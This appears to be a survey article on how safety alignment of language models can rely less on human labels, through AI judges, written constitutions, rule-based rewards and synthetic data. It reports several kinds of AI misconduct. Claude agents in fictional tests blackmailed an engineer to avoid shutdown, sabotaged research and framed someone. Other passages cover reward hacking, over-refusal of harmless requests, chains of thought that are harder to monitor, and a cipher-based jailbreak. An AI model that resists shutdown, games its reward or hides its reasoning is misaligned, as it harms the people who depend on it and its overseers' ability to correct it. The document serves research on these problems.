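# Reducing Human-Annotated Data in the Safety Alignment of Language Models

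## Where human labels enter safety training

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. This does not teach it to refuse requests for help with a crime, so developers add such behaviour afterwards, in a stage called post-training. Safety alignment is the part of post-training that aims to make a model decline or safely handle harmful requests while still answering legitimate ones. It usually relies on human labels, each a single judgement or text that a person supplies for training. A label can be a harm tag, a choice between two answers, a written prompt or a written answer. These types differ considerably in cost and in how long they stay useful.

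A method that needs "less data" may use fewer human labels, fewer training examples, or less computation. These quantities are distinct. One example may have half a dozen labels, and a model may generate a thousand more prompts from one that a person wrote. A method can also often replace human work by running models for longer, which takes more computation.

### One prompt through the pipeline

PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University, includes a question from a user whose company faces a government lawsuit and who wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The question is a convenient example because Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) print it with its labels in *PKU-SafeRLHF*.

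Before anyone labelled the data, the team wrote a policy with 19 harm categories, three grades of severity and a handbook for contested cases. A team writes such rules once, but they affect every later label. The policy lists bribery by name under white-collar crime. The handbook also settles less obvious matters, for example that a safe answer to a dangerous question counts as safe, and that a refusal with an explanation is more helpful than one without.

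The team then wrote example prompts by hand and kept 30 for each category, or 570 in all. These are seed data, the initial human-made examples from which a method generates more. Language models used the examples and the written guidelines to produce 77.6% of the dataset's 44,600 prompts.

A person can also supply the answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone writes the reply that the model ought to give, perhaps one that explains that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. Training then minimises

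loss = −average of log π(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the written answer and π(y | x) the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The average runs over the dataset. The model learns by imitation, and the loss has no term for bad answers. People now write fewer of these answers than they once did: according to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, outputs from stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones in this stage, although human data still matters at the frontier of capability.

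Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. A second route therefore has a model write two answers and asks people to judge them. For the bribery question, answer A explained how to route the money through an intermediary, while answer B warned that bribery is a crime and recommended an attorney. The annotators tagged A as unsafe, assigned it to three harm categories and graded the harm as moderate. They tagged B as safe, then judged it more helpful than A and, separately, less harmful. This produces a preference pair, meaning two answers to one prompt with a record of which is better. For this one pair, annotators supplied two safety tags, a severity grade and two comparisons, in addition to the harm categories.

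### From comparisons to a trained model

A pile of choices is not yet a quantity that an algorithm can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and supposes that

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. A reward model is a language model with an added output that produces r. Developers fit it to the human choices by minimising

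loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the answer people chose and y⁻ the one they rejected.

This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward model that learns from comparisons alone has no fixed threshold between acceptable and unacceptable answers. For another question in PKU-SafeRLHF, which asks how to break into a government database, the annotators tagged both answers as unsafe and severe but judged B less harmful. The comparison teaches the model to prefer B, but a harm tag is needed to convey that B is also unacceptable.

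In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a language model under enough pressure will find answers that score well and read badly, a failure called reward hacking. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, may have met a mild case when their trained models ended summaries with superfluous full stops and spaces. The standard precaution is a penalty for drifting away from the model π₀ with which this stage began:

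maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers that the current model writes. It is zero when the current and old models assign the same probabilities, and grows as the current model gives more probability to text that was improbable under the old one. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Lee and colleagues use a slight variant that weights the reward by 1 − β and the penalty by β, with β at 0.05.

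Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any given reward, the model that maximises the objective above assigns each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r/β). Solved for the reward, this gives r = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the extra term cancels, because both answers share the prompt. What remains is the loss that Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, write out:

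loss = −average of log σ(β · Δ)

Δ = log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))

At the start, π equals π₀ and Δ is zero. Training increases Δ by making the chosen answer more likely, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it needs the same preference pairs, so it does not by itself reduce labeling. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that the implicit rewards of such methods generally rank answers less well than explicit ones. Banerjee and colleagues use each human comparison twice, first running SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the full pairs.

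After training, a judge reads the model's answers to the bribery question and others like it, and decides whether each is harmful, a refusal or correct. The judge can be a person or a model. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that receive a harmful answer, so lower is better. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Alignment tax is the loss of general ability that safety training causes. Evaluation can take a lot of human work even when training takes none. To compare human with AI feedback, Lee and colleagues had three people rate each of about 6,000 answers. None of these roughly 18,000 ratings was used to train a model.

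### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

Much open research on safety alignment starts from labels that other people have already paid for. Two related datasets from Peking University show what producing those labels involves. The first, BeaverTails, dates from July 2023. To build it, Ji, Liu and colleagues (*BEAVERTAILS*) took 7,774 questions from existing sets of red-team questions, which people write to provoke harmful answers. They had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answer these questions several times, which produced 30,207 question-answer pairs.

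More than 70 crowdworkers labelled the question-answer pairs in two stages. They first checked each pair against 14 harm categories and tagged it safe only if it posed no risk under any of them; 57% of the pairs were tagged unsafe. Then they ranked the answers to each question once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness, which yielded 30,144 comparisons for each. In the harmlessness ranking, answers tagged safe in the first stage always ranked above those tagged unsafe.

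A request for a drug recipe shows why separate scales for helpfulness and harmlessness are useful. A complete and accurate recipe is helpful but extremely harmful. Annotators with a single scale must each decide how to weigh the two, and some will prefer the recipe. Combining tagging and ranking caused a related problem. For the first two weeks, crowdworkers did both in a single pass, and disagreement about what counts as a harmless reply to a harmful question left a large portion of the rankings unusable. Splitting the work into stages, with explicit harm categories in the first, raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

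Separate labels also allowed the team to train a cost model for harm alongside a reward model for helpfulness. The cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and from the harm tags, which push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below. Comparisons alone don't set this boundary. In one run the training algorithm adjusted the weight on cost during training, and the average cost of Alpaca-7B's answers fell from 1.04 to −10.25, but the helpfulness reward also fell, from −17.50 to −24.93. With a fixed weight, the reward rose to −8.44, but the cost fell only to −0.80. The training was optimising against the same models that produced these scores, so the scores are better evidence of the trade-off than of safety.

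PKU-SafeRLHF is the larger successor, with 265,000 safety-tagged question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference records. Some records contain separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, while others contain a single overall verdict. Ji, Hong and colleagues report that models trained with the separate judgements did better than those trained with the single verdict. Their harmlessness win rate against their own starting checkpoint was higher by 5.7 percentage points for one model, 5.4 for another and only 0.4 for a third. The comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the judgements, because the separate version also uses more judgements per pair and a different training algorithm.

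The 28 full-time annotators who produced the 166,800 labels had help from GPT-4. The annotation screen showed them its recommended label and analysis, which they could accept or correct. GPT-4 also first checked the quality of 20% of each batch, before human inspectors and then researchers drew their own samples. The team brought in GPT-4 because human annotations had remained inconsistent even after extensive training. The team reports that GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the crowdworkers.

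### Why developers want fewer labels

Developers most readily cite cost as their reason for using fewer human labels. Using 2023 prices, Lee and colleagues estimated that a human preference label cost about $0.67 and an AI label $0.06. They calculated the human figure by multiplying the 304 words an annotator must read by a list price of $0.11 per 50 words. The AI figure covers two calls to GPT-4, with the answers in opposite orders to cancel any bias towards the first or second position. The estimate leaves out annotator training, the difference between experts and crowdworkers, and the work of setting up the AI labeller. It was also based on summarisation, where a wrong choice does little damage.

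Most of the more recent estimates show a wider gap. Banerjee and colleagues priced preference data for training helpful assistants. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid crowdworkers to tag anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments, a task close to the harm tagging done in safety work. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) prices two grades of AI labeller, though for labelling opinions in text, and it has no safety content.

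| Source | Unit | Human price | AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One choice between two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | One preference sample | $1.30–$1.55 | $0.01 |
| Hakimi and colleagues | One comment with a hostility tag | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | One text, three human annotators | £0.41 | At most $0.0025 (self-hosted model); about $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

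The prices in the table are for different units of work, and the highest human price, from Banerjee and colleagues, is a rough estimate. It comes from dividing the crowdworker bill for a 2022 red-teaming project, at least $60,000, by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Workers on that project wrote whole conversations with a model, which takes longer than choosing between two finished answers. The TikTok study's price is per comment, but some comments had several readers, so the $416 total bought about 8,150 individual judgements at roughly five cents each. The last row of the table shows that AI labels are cheap only when the model is cheap to use.

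The price per label also understates the cost of usable data when some labels have to be discarded. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The cost per 100 usable examples was $93.33, because the researchers also had to pay the unreliable workers whose work they discarded.

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much in 2024 as the computation for leading models. That ratio probably overstates labelling's share, because it compares labelling companies' total revenue with the cost of only the final training runs of a few models.

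Buying human labels takes weeks. Lambert describes a small contract of around $500,000 that delivers preference data in weekly batches over six weeks. Much of the early data is wasted while the buyer and vendor work out what the instructions mean, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Buyers need to book work in sought-after fields weeks ahead. Checking can be slower than labelling, as on BeaverTails, where the inspection team became the main bottleneck.

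Preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, because each model has its own tendencies and characteristic mistakes. As the model changes, a reward model that has seen only its early answers becomes unreliable on later ones, a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. A harm label on an old answer is still correct, but the new model may no longer make that mistake, and the label doesn't cover mistakes the model has since acquired. Both Peking University datasets consist of answers from Llama-family models that are now several generations old. Human-written answers for SFT stay useful longer, since that stage does not depend on the model's own output.

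Safety labelling also requires people to read harmful text, which most general labelling does not. OpenAI was criticised for using outsourced workers in Kenya, who earned less than $2 an hour, to do the labelling that made ChatGPT less toxic (Fortune, 2024). Annotators for BeaverTails earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour, roughly twice Beijing's minimum wage or more, and were offered coffee breaks and meditation sessions to relieve the strain. Such measures make the work more bearable, but reducing annotators' exposure to harmful text requires collecting fewer labels.

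Finally, annotators disagree with each other. Anthropic's researchers reported 63% agreement between annotators on their 2022 helpfulness data, where chance would give 50%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) questions the assumption, built into most reward models without comment, that annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. If an annotator is careless or has a different idea of harm, the formula still counts the choice as information about the answers. Some of this disagreement comes from the question, though. When Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators in a pilot for one overall verdict on each comment, agreement was barely above chance, at 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then asked two narrower questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement was between 0.43 and 0.49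 on a similar scale.

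## Replacing human judgements with written rules and an AI judge

In a labelling project, annotators apply written instructions thousands of times. A language model can apply the same instructions, so that people write a page or two of rules and the model makes the individual judgements. Training a model on these judgements with reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). How much human work this saves depends on what the rules cover and whether the model applies them as intended.

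### Constitutional AI

The earliest full version of this approach came from Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out in *Constitutional AI* to train a harmless assistant without asking anyone which answers were harmful. Their "constitution" is a set of short principles in plain English, 16 for each of the method's two stages. The team wrote the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and many are slightly different wordings of the same request for the less harmful answer.

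The first stage starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The next prompt gives a principle that tells the model to point out anything harmful or illegal in its reply. The model writes in its critique that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. It is then asked to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against the hack and mentions the legal risk. This cycle of critique and revision runs four times for each request, with a principle drawn at random each time. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers from all four rounds, about 730,000 in total, without the critiques. To preserve helpfulness, they also included the original assistant's answers to ordinary requests.

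Small models produced better rewrites when they critiqued their answers first, but large models did about as well when asked directly for a rewrite. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms of its own answers, though its rewrites were generally less harmful than the original answers. The team kept the critiques mainly because they let a reader see some of the model's reasoning.

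In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to each harmful prompt. An AI judge reads the prompt, both answers and one randomly chosen principle, then completes a line that names the better option. The label records the judge's confidence as well as its choice:

q = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

The reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model, learns from these labels by minimising

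loss = −average of [q · log σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − q) · log σ(r_B − r_A)]

When q is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When q is between 0 and 1, the loss for a pair is smallest when r_A − r_B equals log(q / (1 − q)), so if the judge is 75% sure of A, the loss is smallest when A's reward is about 1.1 points higher than B's. Using these probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

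Large judges chose more accurately when they reasoned step by step first, but this also made them nearly certain, with q close to 0 or 1. The assistant trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. The team therefore clamped q between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the target score difference for any one pair to 0.41 points. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

Constitutional AI trained its reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated the other 140,335. The assistant at the start of the process had also been trained to be helpful using human comparisons. The method thus removed only one type of human label, the judgement of harm.

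Crowdworkers made about 18,400 comparisons across 24 model versions. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the constitutional models less harmful than a model that had learned from human harm labels. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human labels, because Anthropic had collected them under instructions that asked only for the less harmful answer, which favoured evasive replies. For the test, the team told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained their objections. Old labels become a problem when the instructions change in this way, whereas a developer who relies on written principles can edit them and run the judge again.

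### Rule-based rewards

A principle that asks for the "less harmful" answer leaves the judge to decide what harm is. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles did not significantly affect how harmless the revised answers were, which suggests that the judge's existing notion of harm largely determined the results. Relying on that notion may be good enough for research, but a company with a detailed policy needs the judge to follow it, including on style, such as whether a refusal should lecture the user.

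Human annotators have trouble with loose instructions as well. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes annotators who favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is of no use to someone in another country. The paper's method breaks the policy into propositions that are true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "states an inability to comply", "judges the user" and "provides some of what the user asked for". Rules then rank the combinations. For a request that the model should refuse, a refusal with a brief apology ranks highest, a refusal that scolds the user ranks lower, and any compliance ranks last. For a harmless request, compliance ranks highest.

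A language model acting as grader estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true. The reward for an answer is

R = R_help + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_help comes from a reward model for helpfulness alone, and N is between 18 and 23, depending on whether the right response is to comply, refuse or refuse with particular care. Some of the φ terms are probabilities for a whole rank, such as "ideal". To set the weights w, the team had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, for example one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one harmful answer. The weights minimise

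loss = average of max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

A pair stops contributing once the better answer scores a full point higher. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category would have been enough.

The human safety labels cover 518 answers. Researchers marked each proposition as true or false for every answer, so they made several times 518 separate judgements. They used the results to refine the grader's instructions by hand. Like Constitutional AI, the method also relies on existing human comparisons for helpfulness. For the baseline model, experienced annotators rated four answers to each safety prompt on a scale from 1 to 7, or roughly 27,000 ratings if they covered every prompt.

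Mu and colleagues compared three models of about GPT-4's size. Researchers judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one. The team also gave the models 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and checked the answers with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe.

| Safety training | No disallowed content (researchers) | Harmless requests answered (researchers) | F1 | WildChat answers rated safe |
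|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, and the paper's headline result is the gap between 97.1 and 91.7. But the model with no safety training also has a higher F1 than the human-labelled one, so F1 alone is a poor measure of safety. The human-labelled model gave the fewest unsafe answers on both tests, and the rule-trained model scored higher on F1 because it over-refused far less.

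Much of that over-refusal arose because annotators had supplied too few examples of refusals that deserved a low rank. In its first run, the human-labelled model refused every harmless request in the evaluation, and Mu and colleagues had to repair the data before they could make the comparison. When they cut the human data to 518 answers, the resulting model did slightly worse than the rule-based one on both safety and over-refusal. They call this a ballpark estimate because different people had labelled the two sets.

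Even simple propositions need a capable grader. On the 518 answers, four graders of increasing size were 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% accurate. Models trained with the weaker graders stayed about as safe but refused more harmless requests, so a developer who checks only for harmful answers could miss the problem.

### Deliberative alignment

In both methods so far, the written rules shape the training data or the reward, but the model being trained never receives them and has to infer the policy from thousands of examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the text of the rules to a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers.

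Training begins with a reasoning model that has seen no safety data. For each prompt, the developers insert the relevant part of the safety policy before the conversation, and the model produces a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model with access to the same policy filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so it learns to recall the relevant passages and reason from them without being shown them. The same reward model then provides the reward for reinforcement learning.

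In OpenAI's example, a user hides a request for untraceable payment methods in a letter-substitution code and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought, recalls that the policy forbids helping with wrongdoing, and refuses.

The method uses no human-written or human-rated answers or chains of thought for safety. People write the policy, and each prompt needs a safety category so that it can be paired with the relevant passage of the policy. Models can assign these categories. *STAR-1* (2025), an open version of the method, used GPT-4o for this and DeepSeek-R1 to write the reasoning, with policies adapted from those of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

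OpenAI tested its o1 model against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The test prompts included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. OpenAI reports that o1 was better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because o1 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. Some of the gain may come from having time to think before answering, which OpenAI says earlier models lacked.

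A written chain of thought also lets a person check whether the model applied the policy, but this check may be becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

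### AI feedback against human feedback

None of these results isolates the effect of replacing a human judge with an AI one. The 2023 experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer. They took the conversations and answers from Anthropic's public dataset of human harmlessness comparisons and had Google's PaLM 2 Large make its own choice between the answers. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the AI choices, then used each to train a separate copy of the same small model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

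Human raters judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback, and 64% before either kind of training. The two kinds of feedback performed equally well on summarisation and helpfulness. Combining them did not improve on human feedback alone.

The AI judge in the harmlessness test was much larger than the model it trained, so some of the benefit may have come from passing a stronger model's knowledge to a weaker one. Lee and colleagues tried smaller judges only on the other two tasks, summarisation and helpfulness. On summarisation, raters preferred the trained model to the starting model 68% of the time when the judge was the same size as the trained model, and 71% of the time with the large judge, a difference that was not statistically significant. On helpfulness, the starting model itself served as the judge, and raters preferred the trained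 version to it 66% of the time. A small judge might not do as well on harmlessness, because judging responses to harmful requests may require knowledge that a small model lacks.

When Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, a model was commonly trained first to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, the "teacher", and then on the preferences of GPT-4, the "critic". Any improvement in the second step might simply have come from GPT-4 being the better model, so the researchers had GPT-4 write the answers as well.

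The prompts were the same in each condition. With GPT-3.5 as teacher, AI feedback raised the win rate on an instruction-following test by more than ten percentage points for most of the models tested. But plain fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did as well or better, and once a model had learned from those answers, GPT-4's feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. This was despite the test favouring AI feedback, since the critic was also the final judge.

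Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a toy problem with 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preferences between two of the student's answers can only steer it towards the best of what it already writes, even if none of that is good, so the student improves more by imitating the teacher. They add that choosing between two answers can take a model more computation than writing one, because it has to read both. Comparisons were originally collected because people find choosing easier than writing.

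The study covered instruction following with models from 2023 and early 2024, and its results may not apply to harmlessness. A model can usually produce a refusal of some kind, so its own samples are more likely to include a good answer. The critique also doesn't overturn the finding that AI labels beat human ones for harmlessness, since both versions in that experiment started from the same model. However, Lee and colleagues never fine-tuned the small model directly on PaLM 2 Large's own safe answers. That method takes fewer resources and might also have reached 88%.

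A strong judge may not always be necessary. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) had a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answer each question, criticise other answers using its own as a reference, and then choose which was "best for humanity". The resulting preferences produced significant gains on benchmarks. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) also argues for small judges, but its judge first learns from labelled data, so the method still needs some human labels.

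### Agreement and shared errors

Researchers can check an AI judge by counting how often it picks the answer that people picked. On harmlessness, Lee and colleagues' judge matched the recorded human choice 69.4% of the time with a basic prompt and 72.1% with two worked examples. Its highest agreement rates were 69.1% on helpfulness and 78.0% on summaries.

People do not agree perfectly either. Annotators agreed with each other on 73–77% of the summarisation data, according to an earlier estimate, and on 63% of Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. In the PKU-SafeRLHF project, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers slightly more often than crowdworkers did. AI judges therefore seem to agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. The summarisation result slightly overstates the judge's agreement with people, because Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the human annotator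 had been confident. They give no figure for agreement among people on harmlessness, the case that matters most here.

The format of the question also affects the judgement. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared separate ratings with direct rankings of the same pairs of answers. The ratings and rankings contradicted each other in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI judges. An agreement rate may therefore depend on the format of the question as much as on the judge's understanding of harm.

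A more serious limitation is that agreement rates count errors without showing whether they follow a pattern. Suppose that careful annotators would prefer answer A with probability p, and that a labeller flips each choice at random with probability e. The share of labels in favour of A is then

p′ = e + (1 − 2e) · p

If labels favor A with probability p = 0.9 and each label is flipped at random with probability e = 0.3, the noisy labels favor A with probability p′ = 0.66. A still wins, and collecting more labels helps. Random flips never reverse the majority as long as e is below one half. But an AI judge that misunderstands one type of request makes the same mistake every time the request comes up, so more labels only reinforce the wrong answer in the reward model. A judge with either kind of error could score 72%.

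A single AI judge applies one set of biases to the whole dataset, while a large group of annotators usually brings some variety of background. Crowdworkers can still share a blind spot, as the hotline example shows. Some of the judge's biases are easy to counter. Asking it to compare the answers in both orders cancels position bias, which is strongest in small models. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than using one principle throughout. Neither precaution helps when the judge misjudges harm in the same way regardless of wording or order.

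### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning makes these errors worse because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it became overly harsh with some users and began adding stock reassurance to most of its answers to harmful prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were. A reward model that overrates such phrases will score the answer highly, so researchers can't detect the problem from a rising reward. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

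Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. Their AI judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, so its scores could not become outdated as the model changed. On summarisation, raters preferred the model trained this way to the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for one trained with a reward model built from the same judge's labels. Direct scoring requires more computation because the judge must read every answer the model produces in training, and the model can directly exploit any weakness in the judge.

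Current work often splits the reward into parts, as Mu and colleagues did. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, argue that one overall safety score for a reasoning model invites reward hacking, because it lumps together the chain of thought and the answer. A model may refuse in its answer after spelling out harmful details in its reasoning. Their reward has four terms:

R = R_assess + α₁ · R_harmless + α₂ · R_consistent + α₃ · R_useful

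The first rewards an explicit assessment of whether the request is safe, and the second rewards the absence of harmful content anywhere in the response. The third checks that the reasoning and answer agree, and the fourth rewards giving constructive advice alongside a refusal. The constants α weight the four against each other. To limit the judge's bias, a second language model writes guidelines for each prompt in advance, such as a list of harmful details to look for.

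Sun and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable", a term that usually refers to tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. In their method, a language model still gives the safety scores, following another language model's instructions on what to look for. Sun and colleagues report better safety and less over-refusal than earlier methods on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Their method also changes how safety training is combined with training on mathematics and code, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the split reward.

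### Teaching the reasons

If a model can game its judge, teaching it the principles may be better than rewarding it for satisfying them. Anthropic tested this idea in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which dealt with misbehaviour by autonomous agents rather than the refusal of harmful requests. In fictional scenarios, earlier Claude models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

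The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and used an AI judge to keep only transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Filtering with the reward model from Anthropic's regular RLHF training worked even less well, probably because that model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations. The team then had the model write its responses under extra instructions about ethics, and removed the instructions before training, much as in deliberative alignment. In the new transcripts, the model explained why it declined to misbehave. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

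A much smaller dataset, in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma rather than facing one itself, did equally well with 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the scenarios. It also gave the best results on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour, where training on the scenarios had brought no improvement. In the last and most important step of making the data, Claude rewrote each response using the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons given in an example matter more than the behaviour it demonstrates.

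They also trained models on machine-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. The models learned the constitution better from documents than from the same content rewritten as conversations.

Models wrote all of these examples from a human-written text. The advice experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4, which had already been through conventional safety training, most of it on RLHF conversations. They show that a written constitution can extend existing training to new situations with little further human labelling, but not that it could replace the earlier labels. None of the main tests measured refusal of ordinary harmful requests.

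Seven months later, Lindsey gave a less encouraging account from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models. Lindsey said that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May results already contained some evidence of this. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

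## Generating safety examples with models

An AI judge can replace a human in judging a pair of answers, but the answers and their prompt still have to be written. Prompts take particular effort because a collection of harmful requests is useful only if it covers many kinds of harm in many wordings. Language models now do much of this writing, as they did for PKU-SafeRLHF.

Most methods follow the same loop. A developer gives a language model, the generator, a few seed prompts and asks it for another of the same kind. A filter removes duplicates and unusable text. The model in training, or a stronger one, answers the remaining prompts. Then a judge or a guard model, such as Llama Guard, scores the answers, and the developer trains the model on the best ones or on preference pairs. The loop can then repeat with the improved model. The generation step usually follows Self-Instruct, which Yizhong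 Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. It adds each new prompt to the pool that supplies examples for the next request.

The loop also reproduces any flaw in the seed data, the generator or the scorer.

### Who writes the answers

A safety preference pair needs a bad answer as well as a good one, but a well-aligned model such as GPT-4 usually refuses to write the bad one. In *SAFER-INSTRUCT*, Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023) avoided this problem by starting with harmful text that people had already written. They trained a small LLaMA model to read an answer and write a prompt that could have produced it. The model then wrote prompts for about 22,000 texts, including comments from a hate-speech corpus and posts from Reddit forums on illegal schemes. Each original text became the rejected answer to its prompt.

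GPT-4, acting as the outside expert, discarded prompts it classified as safe to answer, wrote the preferred answers to the others and checked its own work. This left 10,254 pairs. One researcher inspected 200 of them and found 96% valid in every part.

The team trained Alpaca-7B on 9,000 pairs, half from this safety data and half for helpfulness. They trained another copy on 9,000 pairs from Anthropic's human-labelled data. GPT-4 judged 85.9% of the first model's answers safe, against 71.8% for the second and 39.6% for Alpaca before training. However, a third of the test prompts came from the Safer-Instruct data. On the other two thirds, the first model scored about 92% and the second about 84%, while Beaver, an Alpaca model trained on the human-labelled BeaverTails data, also reached 92%. The machine-made pairs therefore worked better than the same number of Anthropic's, but they beat BeaverTails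 only on prompts from the Safer-Instruct data.

An expert model also passes on its mistakes. On the Safer-Instruct test prompts, only 59.7% of GPT-4's answers were safe, although it had marked such prompts as unsafe to answer during filtering. A model trained on GPT-4's filtered answers responded safely to 73.0% of the test prompts. When Shi and colleagues replaced every preferred answer in the training data with the same one-sentence refusal, the figure rose to 96.7%. They suggest that some harmful answers had slipped through the filter, or that GPT-4's tendency to give harmless replies to malicious prompts had taught the trained model to engage with such prompts. The fixed refusal avoids both problems, but it doesn't help a user who asks about self-harm and needs support.

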